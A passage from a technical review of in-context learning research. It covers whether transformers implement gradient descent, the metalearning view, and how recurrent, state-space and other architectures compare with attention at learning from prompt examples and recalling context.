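*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) separates two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The hand-chosen weights prove this for linear regression. The second is that transformers trained on natural text learn in context this way, whatever the task. Regression models can't establish the second claim, because they were trained only on regression problems.

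Shen and colleagues looked for signs of gradient descent in the language model LLaMa-7B. They gave it eight labelled news articles in ten orders, and its predictions changed with the order. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order can't matter. Variants that process examples one by one are also sensitive to order, but much less than LLaMa was.

They also fine-tuned the model on the examples they had used as prompts. Prompting was usually more accurate. On the news articles, fine-tuning reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 69%. Reordering the examples in the prompt also changed the model's ten most likely tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did.

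These results are strong evidence against Dai and colleagues' 2023 claim that prompting a language model amounts to fine-tuning it. They are weaker evidence against von Oswald's hypothesis, in which gradient descent trains a small model represented inside the large one. Shen and colleagues tried to imitate this by fine-tuning only part of one layer, but they couldn't search every possible part. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

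Two of their other objections concern the weights. At LLaMa's size, the hand-chosen solution would have zeros for more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices, and LLaMa's matrices are nowhere near that sparse. This objection isn't very strong, because a network could represent the same inputs in a rotated form, and the matrices would then have few zeros. The other is that the right step size depends on the number of examples, while frozen weights keep it constant. If the prompt above contained each of its two examples ten times, the layer would predict 30 instead of 3. Softmax could help, since its attention weights always add up to one, but the construction leaves it out.

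A more basic difficulty is that few prompts look like regression. Garg and colleagues illustrate in-context learning with the French words "maison" and "chat", each followed by its English translation, and then "chien". Gradient descent on those two pairs could not produce "dog" unless the model already knew the word. Earlier layers would have to represent the words so that one small adjustment switches the output to English. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that this can work on a small scale, with a transformer whose earlier layers turned sine waves into a form that one step of gradient descent could fit. In a language model, in-context learning would depend mostly on such representations, and the regression experiments don't explain how the earlier layers learn to produce them.

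### Emergent and explicitly trained learning

In their study of DNA models, Breslow and colleagues assume that emergent in-context learning, which comes from training on natural data, and the learning of explicitly metatrained models are "fundamentally distinct phenomena". If that were true, the experiments of 2001 and 2016 would say little about GPT-3. Their main reason is that explicitly metatrained models generalise poorly. A model trained on linear functions and cosines, for example, fails when a task combines the two, whereas language models cope with many kinds of task. (Mishra and Khashabi also co-wrote this study and the 2026 one, so the three papers are not independent support for the distinction.)

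The poor generalisation is real, but a single phenomenon can explain it. If both cases are metalearning, an outer loop that covers two families of functions should produce a narrow learner, and one that covers a vast range of text should produce a broader one. Raventós and colleagues started with a transformer that could handle only its training tasks and got it to learn new ones just by adding training tasks of the same kind. Breslow, Han and colleagues still distinguish two phenomena in their 2026 paper, but they note that recent robotics work calls the distinction into question, because explicitly metatrained systems have succeeded in situations unlike those in training.

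Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), the group behind the gradient-descent construction, acknowledge in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that their earlier models relied on explicit metalearning. They therefore trained new transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item is the previous one multiplied by a matrix that stays the same within a sequence but differs between sequences.

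With single numbers, such a sequence might run 1, 2, 4, which contains the two examples from the start of this section, (1, 2) and (2, 4). To use these pairs, a transformer first has to join neighbouring items. The team found that transformers learn to do this. After training, the team could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. Later layers then behaved like gradient-based learning on the pairs, and the same transformers could also learn tasks from examples in a prompt.

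This shows that next-token prediction can produce a gradient-based learner without anyone marking inputs and answers, but not that training on text does so. The training data was still artificial, and every sequence followed one hidden rule throughout, so by the definition used here these models were explicitly metatrained too.

### Several procedures from one kind of training

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that the same small transformer can learn in different ways depending on its data. They trained it to predict Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and they varied the number of chains in the training data.

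A network can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can work out which training chain produced the sequence and recall that chain's table, which takes little evidence but fails on a new chain. It can also count what has followed the current state so far, which takes more evidence but works on any chain. If a sequence begins A, C, A, B, A, C, A, counting gives a probability of 2/3 that C comes next and 1/3 that B does.

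The transformer learned to recall when it was trained on few chains and to count when it was trained on many. When trained on an intermediate number, it first learned to count, then switched to recalling after more training. Gibson and colleagues looked for the circuits responsible by replacing the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed. Counting relied on an induction head, while recalling relied on a different circuit that summarised the whole sequence and used the summary to adjust later layers.

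The two circuits closely resemble task learning and task recognition, and here both came from training a single architecture on next-token prediction. A two-layer network with ten symbols is much simpler than a language model, but if training can produce two procedures even there, we shouldn't expect to find only one in a model trained on the internet. Small details of training can also matter. For instance, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that longer contexts delay the formation of induction heads.

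The metalearning explanation is compatible with this variety because it concerns the origin of the ability, not the procedure. Some results suggest that models can acquire the ability from the same source but use different procedures. For example, Riechers and colleagues trained a GRU, which has no attention heads, and it nearly matched their transformer. The two models must have used different mechanisms, but they had the same training data and objective.

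Comparable evidence for language models would require training them from scratch on texts with different amounts of practice at in-context learning, then examining their circuits. Researchers have so far done these two kinds of experiment separately. Chen, Zhao and colleagues weakened few-shot learning by removing parallel structures, one source of such practice, from the training text, but they didn't trace which circuits the change affected. If in-context learning consistently grew with the amount of practice, while the circuits differed between models or tasks, that would support a shared origin in the practice. If some circuit for learning new tasks developed just as well without the practice, its origin would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in the architecture.

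Breslow, Han and colleagues found that across five of six kinds of data, including text, DNA and proteins, much the same tasks benefited from correct examples. This could be because the models share a learning procedure, or because some tasks are easier to learn even with different procedures. Finding gradient descent inside a language model also wouldn't prove that metalearning had put it there, since the hand-chosen weights perform the same step without any training.

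## Can networks other than transformers learn in context?

Many can. LSTMs, state-space models, convolutional networks and plain feedforward networks have all learned from examples in their input, and so has a simulated chemical reaction. But transformers do it more reliably in many tests, and recurrent networks often fail to learn in context when they can do well in training by memorising answers instead.

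Chan and colleagues found in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks, and concluded that architecture and training data both matter. Irie and Gershman object to treating the ability as special to transformers, because an LSTM already had it in 2001. A network may be capable of in-context learning and still not acquire it from a particular kind of training, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. The evidence in this section comes from small models trained from scratch on controlled tasks. Most experiments measure either few-shot accuracy or the error on a new input after several examples.

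### Recurrent networks that memorised

Chan's team used the task described earlier, in which a network receives eight labelled characters and must label a ninth. They replaced the transformer with an LSTM or a plain recurrent network and kept everything else, including the parts that turn images and labels into lists of numbers. They tried both networks with 2 and 12 layers, and ran each version 15 times with different learning rates and warm-up periods. None of the 60 recurrent runs labelled unfamiliar characters better than chance.

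The transformers were also at least as good as the recurrent networks at remembering the labels of familiar characters, so Chan and colleagues reject the explanation that recurrent networks simply tend to memorise.

The team matched the networks in depth, width and approximate number of parameters. The 12-layer transformer had about 831,000 parameters and the 12-layer LSTM about 628,000. Both totals include identical image and label encoders. Without these encoders, the LSTM was about a third smaller than the transformer.

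The difference in memory was much larger. Each layer was 64 units wide, so an LSTM layer carried 128 numbers from one step to the next, 64 in its memory cell and 64 in its output. A transformer layer kept a key and a value of 64 numbers each for all 17 positions in the sequence, or 2,176 numbers in total. To match that memory, the 12-layer LSTM would have needed to be 17 times as wide, with about 114 million parameters, so an experimenter can match the two kinds of network in parameters or in memory, but not both.

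In *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023) used 1,512 training runs to repeat the experiment with thirteen architectures. Two were transformers, with the designs of GPT-2 and Llama 2. Three were recurrent (a plain RNN, an LSTM and a GRU), and two were convolutional. The other six were newer alternatives to attention, including the state-space models S4 and Mamba; Hyena, which uses very long convolutions; and RetNet, which is similar to attention but has no softmax.

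All three recurrent networks learned in context in their best runs when at least 90% of the training sequences were bursty (contained the character to be labelled). The GRU did so even at 50%. Every architecture except one of the convolutional networks succeeded at least once. But the recurrent networks failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute their successes to lucky choices of settings such as learning rate and depth.

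The architectures differed in how readily they used the context. When 50% of training sequences were bursty, Llama 2 and Hyena relied much more on the context than on memorisation, while GPT-2, a transformer like Llama 2, did not. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because the two transformers encode token positions differently. Even when every training sequence contained the answer, S4, RetNet, and the recurrent and convolutional networks still mostly memorised. RetNet learned in context in only 2 of its 108 runs, yet it was among the best architectures on tasks that memorising couldn't solve, so its failure here reflects a tendency to memorise more than an inability to learn in context.

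Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, used a related task and got a similar result. In the version for people, seven images and seven digits alternated in a ring, with a copy of one of the images in the middle. The right answer was the digit three places clockwise from that image in the ring. Each training image always had the same digit, so people could either discover the rule or memorise the pairs. The networks received the ring as a sequence, followed by the middle image.

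When the training images were highly varied, small two-layer transformers applied the rule almost perfectly to new images. LSTMs and feedforward networks with the same number of layers and parameters did well in training but didn't learn the rule. People trained on varied images scored 85.7% on new ones. Their success may not rule out recurrence as the reason the LSTMs failed, even though Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield note that the brain resembles a recurrent network more than a transformer. The ring stayed on the screen while people answered, so they could look up the image and count three places. The LSTMs had to retain all seven images and digits before they knew which one would matter.

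### Tasks that memorising can't solve

Lee and colleagues also tested the thirteen architectures on three tasks with a new problem in every prompt. In associative recall, the prompt lists arbitrary pairs and then repeats the first item of one pair. After "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b", the answer is 3. The other two tasks are linear regression and working out which of several clusters a point belongs to.

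Each architecture had at least 243 training runs across three levels of difficulty, and the smaller ones had 81 more at a larger size. In their best runs, all thirteen architectures learned the easiest version of every task. This is good evidence that in-context learning doesn't require attention.

Larger differences appeared at the hardest level. With 31 examples in the prompt, the two transformers, Mamba and RetNet matched ridge regression on linear functions. These four, Hyena and two other recent designs were among the best at recall. On clusters, most of the recent designs and the transformers beat logistic regression, and the LSTM came close to them. However, the best scores of the recurrent networks depended on a few lucky combinations of settings, and Lee and colleagues had difficulty reproducing them.

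The networks were trained on prompts with up to 32 examples and then tested with as many as 1,024. An ideal learner would keep improving or level off. The performance of the transformers and state-space models fell most sharply, while the older recurrent networks held up better, and the LSTM and GRU became competitive on linear regression. A transformer can store all 1,024 examples, but this doesn't help much if it was never trained to use so many.

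*Counterfactual reasoning* (Miller, Schölkopf and Guo, 2025) found even smaller differences on a more complicated regression task. Each prompt has its own slope, and each example has its own noise. Suppose the slope is 2 and one example has the input 3 and the output 7. Since 2 × 3 is 6, the noise is 1. The network has to predict what the output would have been if the input had been 5, with the same noise, and the right answer is 2 × 5 + 1, or 11. The prompt includes neither the slope nor the noise, so the network has to estimate the slope from up to 50 examples and then go back to one particular example, whose number appears only at the end of the prompt.

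The transformer had 12 layers, and the LSTM, GRU and plain recurrent network had 3 each. All were 256 units wide. By a rough count, the transformer had six times as many parameters as the LSTM. The transformer learned fastest from the first few examples and reached the lowest error, but it did not differ significantly from the LSTM or the GRU. The plain recurrent network did significantly worse than the others with 17 or more examples.

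The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the networks were equally good, especially as the test used only 100 sequences. But the result does show that a well-tuned LSTM can come close to a much larger transformer, even on a task that involves finding one example among many. The LSTM had room to store all the examples, since its state held 1,536 numbers and the 50 examples contained 500, five for each input and five for each output.

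The GRU did better than the plain recurrent network in this experiment even though both had a state of 768 numbers, so memory size doesn't explain all of the results. The GRU's gates probably explain its advantage, much as Younger and colleagues thought in 2001 that the input gate helped the LSTM.

Miller and colleagues also removed the attention layers from their transformer, which then gained nothing from additional examples. This is expected, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Recurrent networks move information through their state, so the experiment shows that transformers need attention to learn in context, but not that other networks do.

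In another test, the networks received a short history of a predator and a prey population and had to predict how both populations would have changed from a different starting point. The plain recurrent network had the lowest average error and the transformer the highest, but the uncertainty was too large to rank the networks.

### Hidden Markov models, formal languages and Mamba

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) found in-context learning in both LSTMs and transformers. They trained the networks to predict artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models. At test time, each prompt joined several short examples from one of the hidden Markov models, and the network had to complete the last example.

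The LSTM did better than the transformers. Later papers don't always report this correctly. The introduction to "Is Attention Required for ICL?", for example, swaps the findings of Xie's team and Chan's. The LSTM's advantage makes sense for this kind of text. The ideal predictor keeps a running estimate of which model produced the text and which hidden state that model is in, and it updates the estimate after every symbol, so it doesn't need to go back to earlier symbols. In Elmoznino and colleagues' experiments, Mamba also did better than a transformer on such text, which fits this explanation.

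In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that transformers were clearly better than recurrent and convolutional networks at learning formal languages in context. They gave each network strings from a randomly generated language and tested whether it could continue a new string according to the language's rules. The transformers had developed attention heads like the induction heads in the last section, but these matched several symbols instead of one. Building such heads into the other architectures improved their performance.

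In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, Park and colleagues (2024) found that Mamba roughly matched transformers on standard regression tasks and beat them at learning sparse parities, where the answer depends on whether a few hidden inputs contain an odd number of ones. Mamba did worse than transformers when it had to retrieve specific items from the prompt. A hybrid of Mamba and attention did well on both kinds of task.

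### Networks that receive the whole prompt at once

A feedforward network has neither attention nor a state, but it can still learn in context if it receives the whole prompt as one list of numbers, with a separate set of weights for each position. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, found that such networks were competitive with transformers when both were trained with the same amount of computation.

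Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention*, simulated a more unusual learner. In their system, a fixed total amount of material changes back and forth between several chemical species, say A and B. The input sets the speed of every reaction:

$$k_r=\exp(b_r+K_r\cdot z)$$

Here $z$ is a list of all the numbers in the context and the query. Training adjusts the number $b_r$ and the list $K_r$ for each reaction $r$. The concentrations eventually settle at fixed values, and the network's answer is a weighted combination of them.

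The task was to find which item in the context resembled the query. The items came from clusters, and Floyd and colleagues tested the system on clusters that had not appeared in training, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. With few clusters and little training data, the system memorised the clusters instead and failed on new ones, as neural networks do.

The smallest version shows what the system needs in order to compare items. Suppose the context contains two numbers, the query equals one of them, and there are two species. With $b_r=0$, the concentration of A settles at

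$$C_A=\frac{e^{A\cdot z}}{e^{A\cdot z}+e^{B\cdot z}}$$

as a share of the total, where the lists $A$ and $B$ come from training. There is more A than B whenever $(A-B)\cdot z$ is positive, so the answer depends on the sign of a single weighted sum of the three input numbers.

If the query always equals the larger number in the context, a weighted sum of the inputs is enough to find the match. For the context 5, 2 and the query 5, the network can subtract the second number from the first, get a positive result and choose the first. But if the query can equal either number, no weighted sum works. In both (5, 2, 5) and (−5, −2, −5), the query matches the first number, but any weighted sum that is positive for one input is negative for the other. In the simulations, accuracy stayed at about 50%.

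Adding a third species solves the problem. Each concentration then depends on a sum of three exponentials instead of one, so inputs that point in opposite directions can produce the same answer. The three-species system learned to match the query to either number. Larger systems needed roughly as many species as items in the context, or more, because the final concentrations have to distinguish all the possible answers.

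This is clear evidence that comparing a query with earlier items doesn't require attention, but not that chemistry could do what a language model does. The system receives the whole context at once and can't read a longer one than it was built for. Its output identifies the matching item rather than a new label, and Floyd's team trained it explicitly on this one kind of problem. They propose a way to build a chemical network that could do the task in a laboratory, but their results come from simulations.

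### What explains the conflicting results?

The next table compares the results for recurrent and state-space networks with those for transformers. The third column shows whether a network could do well in training by memorising answers.

| Study | Task | Memorising enough in training? | Recurrent and state-space networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Label a character | Yes, mostly | At chance in every recurrent run | Learned, given suitable data |
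| Lee and colleagues | Same | Yes, mostly | Recurrent networks usually memorised; Mamba often learned | Llama 2 learned more readily than GPT-2 |
| Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield | Find an image and count three places | Yes | LSTMs failed | Learned, given varied images |
| Lee and colleagues | Recall, regression, clusters | No | All learned the easiest versions | Among the best at the hardest level |
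| Miller and colleagues | Regression with a changed input | No | LSTM and GRU close to the transformer | Fastest with few examples |
| Xie and colleagues | Text from hidden Markov models | No | LSTM ahead | Learned |
| Akyürek and colleagues | New formal languages | No | Behind | Ahead |
| Park and colleagues | Regression and retrieval | No | Mamba level on regression, behind on retrieval | Better at retrieval |

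The LSTM's outright failures all come from tasks that allowed memorising. In Santoro and colleagues' 2016 experiment, which used the same collection of characters as Chan's but reshuffled the labels, the LSTM did learn in context. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the comparison suggests that the LSTM in Chan's experiment could have used the context if it had been unable to rely on memorising during training.

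Chan's recurrent networks were no better than transformers at memorising, but memorising may still have been easier for them than learning in context. From the start of training, an attention layer compares the current position with every earlier one, so it only has to learn what to compare. An LSTM also has to learn to store an image in a form that it can compare with another image several steps later. Until it can do this, the context doesn't help, but each label it memorises lowers the loss immediately. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the rare successes that Lee and colleagues found.

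Whether a transformer learns in context also depends partly on chance. When Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield sampled training images according to Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, about half of their transformers learned the rule and the rest did no better than guessing on new images. An attention-only version of Mishra and colleagues' SNAIL also failed on bandit problems in 2017. A few failed runs are therefore weak evidence that an architecture can't learn something.

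The transformer architecture doesn't determine what a model learns from its context either. For *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues trained transformers on random sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous three. The transformers learned to count what had followed each combination of three symbols. They kept using these counts on new sequences in which each symbol depended only on the previous one, although counting what had followed each single symbol would have been more accurate. Transformers trained on both kinds of sequence used the right counts for each.

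Depth seems less important in comparing architectures, since Chan's recurrent networks failed with both 2 and 12 layers, and Miller's did well with 3. But depth matters among transformers, as Miller and colleagues found by spreading eight attention heads over different numbers of layers. With all eight heads in one layer, the error was no lower after 50 examples than after one. Transformers with four or eight layers did best.

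Memory explains more of the results in the lower half of the table. "General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers" compared LSTMs, transformers and other networks on image tasks made by scrambling the pixels and labels. A network's in-context learning was limited more by how much state it could use than by how many parameters it had. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on very many could learn from unfamiliar sets of images.

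How much memory a network needs depends on whether it can summarise the examples as they arrive. For linear regression with eight inputs, a learner can discard the examples, however many there are, and keep only 44 running totals (36 sums of products of two inputs and 8 sums of an input times the answer). A list of arbitrary pairs can't be summarised this way, so a learner that doesn't know which pair it will need has to keep them all. This would explain why Mamba matched transformers on regression but not on retrieval, and why Xie's LSTM did so well on hidden Markov models.

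However, a larger state doesn't guarantee success. Huisman and colleagues' very large LSTM still did no better than chance on photographs. A shortage of memory also can't explain the failures in Chan's experiment, because the final test involved only two kinds of character and two labels, and the 12-layer LSTM had 1,536 numbers in which to store them. So recurrent networks fail for at least two reasons. On some tasks they don't have enough memory, and on others they do, but training rarely finds weights that use it.

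These results support a modest version of Irie and Gershman's claim. Attention isn't necessary for in-context learning, but architecture affects how easily a network acquires the ability and which tasks it can learn in context. Older recurrent networks need more favourable training than transformers, while some recent ones, such as Mamba, perform nearly as well as transformers except on retrieval.

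### Thirteen small language models

Lee and colleagues also trained all thirteen architectures on text. They trained models of about 33 million parameters on 5.12 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using words a young child would know. They then measured how much the loss fell from earlier to later tokens in the context. It fell most for the transformers and Mamba, followed by the other recent designs that had done well on the artificial tasks.

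In most architectures, this measure improved abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues had seen the same jump in transformers and linked it to induction heads, but most of these models have no attention heads. Something else must do the same job in them, and Lee and colleagues leave open what it is. The measure also showed differences that the average loss did not. The LSTM and one of the convolutional networks predicted the stories about equally well overall, but their scores for using the context differed widely. The LSTM had done better than that network on all the artificial tasks.

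The team then tried few-shot prompts made of short sentences, such as one about a girl eating ice cream followed by one saying she is happy. The models had to finish the last example with "happy" or "sad". Accuracy rose with the first few examples and soon levelled off. Lee and colleagues think the models had mainly learned that the answer had to be one of those two words, much as GPT-3 did on LAMBADA.

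When the prompt swapped the two label words, most of the models, including the small transformers, failed to follow the swap. Only Hyena improved steadily with more examples, up to five of each kind. With normal labels, however, its accuracy fell as the number of examples grew, and the team could not reconcile the two results. At this size, the architectures differed in how well they used earlier text, but hardly any could learn a new meaning for a familiar word.

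## What does attention add in large language models?

Attention lets a language model find one particular item in a long context and reproduce it exactly. Language models without attention can still learn from examples in a prompt. Mamba models trained on ordinary text do about as well as transformers on many few-shot tasks, but they make mistakes when looking up a phone number in a long list. A model with only a few attention layers can do both the few-shot tasks and the lookup.

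### LSTM language models before GPT-3

In-context learning became widely known through GPT-2 and GPT-3, not through the LSTMs that had been a standard design for language models before them. One possible reason is that LSTM language models made little use of distant text. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) altered the text before each word that a trained LSTM had to predict and measured the effect on perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss.

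The LSTM's perplexity when given only the last 150 tokens of a news article, or the last 250 of a Wikipedia article, was within about 1% of its perplexity with all the earlier text. Shuffling the tokens more than 50 back did not change its perplexity, but replacing them with unrelated text did. The LSTM therefore retained roughly what the distant text was about, but not the order of its words.

This would make it very hard to learn from a long prompt. In a list of labelled film reviews, only the order of the words shows which label belongs to which review. A network that ignores order beyond 50 tokens could learn how the labels relate to the reviews from at most the last few examples.

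The LSTM also copied words mainly from nearby text. For words that had last appeared more than 50 tokens earlier, deleting those appearances raised its perplexity by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%. For words that had appeared within the last 50 tokens, deleting those appearances raised perplexity by almost 9%. Khandelwal and colleagues then added a cache, which stores the network's earlier states with the words that followed them and favours words whose stored states resemble the current one. The cache helped most with words that had last appeared far back, whose perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 53% higher without it. Like the cache, an attention layer compares the current position with every stored one.

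These LSTMs were trained on only 0.9 million and 2.1 million tokens, which may have been too few. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) made a fairer comparison in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, about 23 billion tokens, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. For a given number of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but they did worse on later tokens.

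A shortage of text therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, Kaplan and colleagues measured loss at different positions in the context, which also depends on remembering names and topics, and they did not test few-shot learning. Their transformers had at most 1.5 billion parameters, a size at which few-shot learning was still weak. The experiment doesn't show what an LSTM as large as GPT-3 would have learned.

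### Few-shot learning without attention

Mamba is a better test because researchers have trained it on ordinary text at a much larger scale. *Is Mamba Capable of In-Context Learning?* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) tested Mamba language models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five examples of one of 27 simple tasks, such as forming a plural, naming a country's capital or picking an element from a list.

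Few-shot accuracy rose with model size. The largest Mamba matched Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same dataset, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. It came close to LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. Mamba consistently outperformed RWKV, another recurrent design, at similar sizes, so the details of the recurrence matter too.

Mamba's training text was not arranged into episodes, so its in-context learning is good evidence that next-token prediction on text can produce this ability without attention. But the tasks required little memory, since each prompt held only five short examples. A model that has already learned the capitals of many countries only has to recognise the task from the prompt.

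*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) compared larger models under stricter conditions. It trained a transformer, a Mamba, a Mamba-2 (a faster successor) and a hybrid on the same text, each with about 8 billion parameters. Of the hybrid's 56 layers, 24 are Mamba-2, 4 are attention and 28 are feedforward layers, which process each position separately. Two of Mamba's designers, Tri Dao and Albert Gu, co-wrote the study, so its unfavourable findings about Mamba are unlikely to reflect bias against it.

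The table shows percent accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25.

| Model | Training tokens | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 38.3 | 46.3 |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 28.6 | 28.0 |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 28.9 | 29.2 |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 45.7 | 50.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 47.3 | 48.7 |
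| Hybrid | 3.5 trillion | 51.5 | 53.6 |

After 1.1 trillion tokens of training, five examples raised the transformer's score by 8 points but barely changed the scores of the two Mamba models. Another version of the test left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the full text of each answer. All three models then scored between 37% and 40%, with or without examples. The Mamba models therefore had the knowledge but apparently had trouble connecting an answer with its letter, which requires looking back at the list of options.

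More training mostly solved this problem. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored slightly higher than the transformer when neither was given examples, and 1.4 points lower when both were given five. The transformer still gained more from the examples, 4.4 points compared with 1.5 for Mamba-2. On five other standard tests of language understanding, Mamba-2 had the higher average score.

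### Looking up a phone number

More training did not help Mamba-2 with exact lookup. Waleffe and colleagues gave the models a list of random names and phone numbers, two solved examples of a lookup, and another person on the list to look up. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the longest context in its training. Both Mamba models began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens. Their wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so the models had stored some information about each entry, but not precisely enough.

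Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, found the same weakness in smaller models. With 70 or more entries in the phone book, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Yet Mamba models generally had a slightly lower average loss on text than Pythia models of the same size. Models with similar average loss can therefore differ greatly in how well they use their context, partly because few tokens in ordinary text depend on an exact lookup.

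The order of the prompt also matters. When Waleffe and colleagues named the person before showing the phone book, the Mamba models did better, though they still made mistakes well before 4,096 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on a similar task, giving them a short search string and then a sequence that contained it. Networks with a fixed-size state solved this even for sequences much longer than those in training, and they did better than some of the transformers. A network that receives the query first can discard irrelevant text as it processes the sequence, but in a few-shot prompt the question normally comes last.

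### What a fixed-size state can hold

A network with a fixed-size state can't recall every prompt once prompts are long enough, because there are then more possible prompts than states. Suppose a prompt states whether each of four people is coming to dinner, so there are $2^4=16$ possible prompts. If the network's state can take only eight values, which is three bits of memory, at least two prompts must leave it in the same state. It then behaves identically after both, so it can't repeat both correctly. It can repeat at most eight of the sixteen prompts.

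Jelassi and colleagues prove the general version. If a network has $|S|$ possible states and has to copy a random sequence of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$, then

$$P(\text{error})\ \ge\ 1-\frac{|S|}{D^{L}}$$

This gives an error rate of at least 1/2 for four dinner guests, at least 3/4 for five, and more than 99% for ten. The result applies to LSTMs, Mamba and every other network with a fixed-size state, however many parameters they have and however long they train.

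A transformer avoids the limit because it stores more keys and values as the text gets longer. Jelassi and colleagues also describe a two-layer transformer that copies much as an induction head does, but it matches the last few tokens instead of only the last one. To copy random sequences, it only needs a width that grows with the logarithm of their length.

But large models are far from this limit. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each contains 32,000 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so even this small state has room for about 2,000 tokens. By a rough count, the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has a state of about 59 million numbers across its layers. That is far more than it needs to store a 500-token phone book, so the theorem can't explain why the model fails at that length.

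### Unused memory

Part of the explanation is that ordinary training doesn't teach these networks to use the memory they have. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied linear attention, which omits softmax and can store everything in a table of fixed size. The newer versions they tested also erase or fade old entries.

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained language models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text. The models with linear attention, which stores the context in a fixed-size table of numbers, were worse than an ordinary transformer at completing rare phrases from earlier in the context. To find out how much such a table can hold, they then trained small networks to store random pairs and retrieve one item when given the other. A table with $S$ numbers could hold about $S/32$ pairs, and the number of parameters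 made little difference. At the size of one layer in their language models, a design called DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

They also tested copying in two of the language models by showing each a passage twice and measuring how often it predicted the next token correctly the second time. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the model with ordinary attention was right 95.4% of the time and the DeltaNet model 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet barely exceeded the 50% it scored the first time through. After extra training on copying, it reached 99.8%, so its table had already been large enough for the task.

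This extra training reduced DeltaNet's accuracy on text it had not already seen from 49.4% to 22.4%. Lindqvist and Orvieto applied a less damaging method to four linear-attention designs during the last fifth of training. They repeated some sentences later in the same context and gave more weight to tokens that distant text helps to predict. On average, the models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points, while their perplexity on ordinary text rose by 2. Their loss on rare phrases repeated from far back fell to that of a normally trained transformer. The same training helps transformers too, so it doesn't entirely remove the advantage of attention.

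These results measure recall rather than the learning of new tasks, but they still matter for the metalearning explanation. In a sample of the text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the context. That was enough practice for models with ordinary attention to learn exact copying, but not for models with linear attention. Whether a body of text contains enough practice therefore depends partly on the architecture trained on it.

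The difference was largest when the text contained an exact cue. When a rare token returned after at least 512 tokens and followed the same token as before, the linear-attention models gave it only about half as much probability as the transformer. The gap was much smaller when a different token came before it. In another test, Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the models a document in which they had changed the answer to a trivia question. When asked the question, the transformer gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and the best linear-attention model 14.4%. When prompted with the four words before the answer in the document, they gave it 73.8% and 60.3% of the time.

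### Finding an item by its content

Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove that attention and state-space models are each better at some parts of in-context regression. They score a network by its total excess loss, which is how much worse it does than the ideal predictor over the whole sequence. They separate three jobs: pairing each answer with its input, keeping a running estimate of the hidden rule, and finding the past input to which the estimate should apply.

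A state-space model keeps a better running estimate than attention does, at least among the simplest networks. A single layer of linear attention weights all the examples in its context window equally, whereas a single state-space layer gradually reduces the weight of older ones. This gradual reduction is the best possible method if an example's weight can depend only on its age. In long sequences, the attention layer's excess loss is at least 15% higher, even with the best choice of window. Deeper networks of both kinds can avoid this restriction. But when Arda and colleagues trained practical one-layer models, the transformer still tended to weight examples evenly and Mamba-2 to favour recent ones.

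State-space models also need less memory than attention when each answer arrives a fixed number of steps after its input. A short convolution can pair each input with its answer, so the state only has to hold the running estimate. Attention needs a context window that grows with the length of the sequence to do as well.

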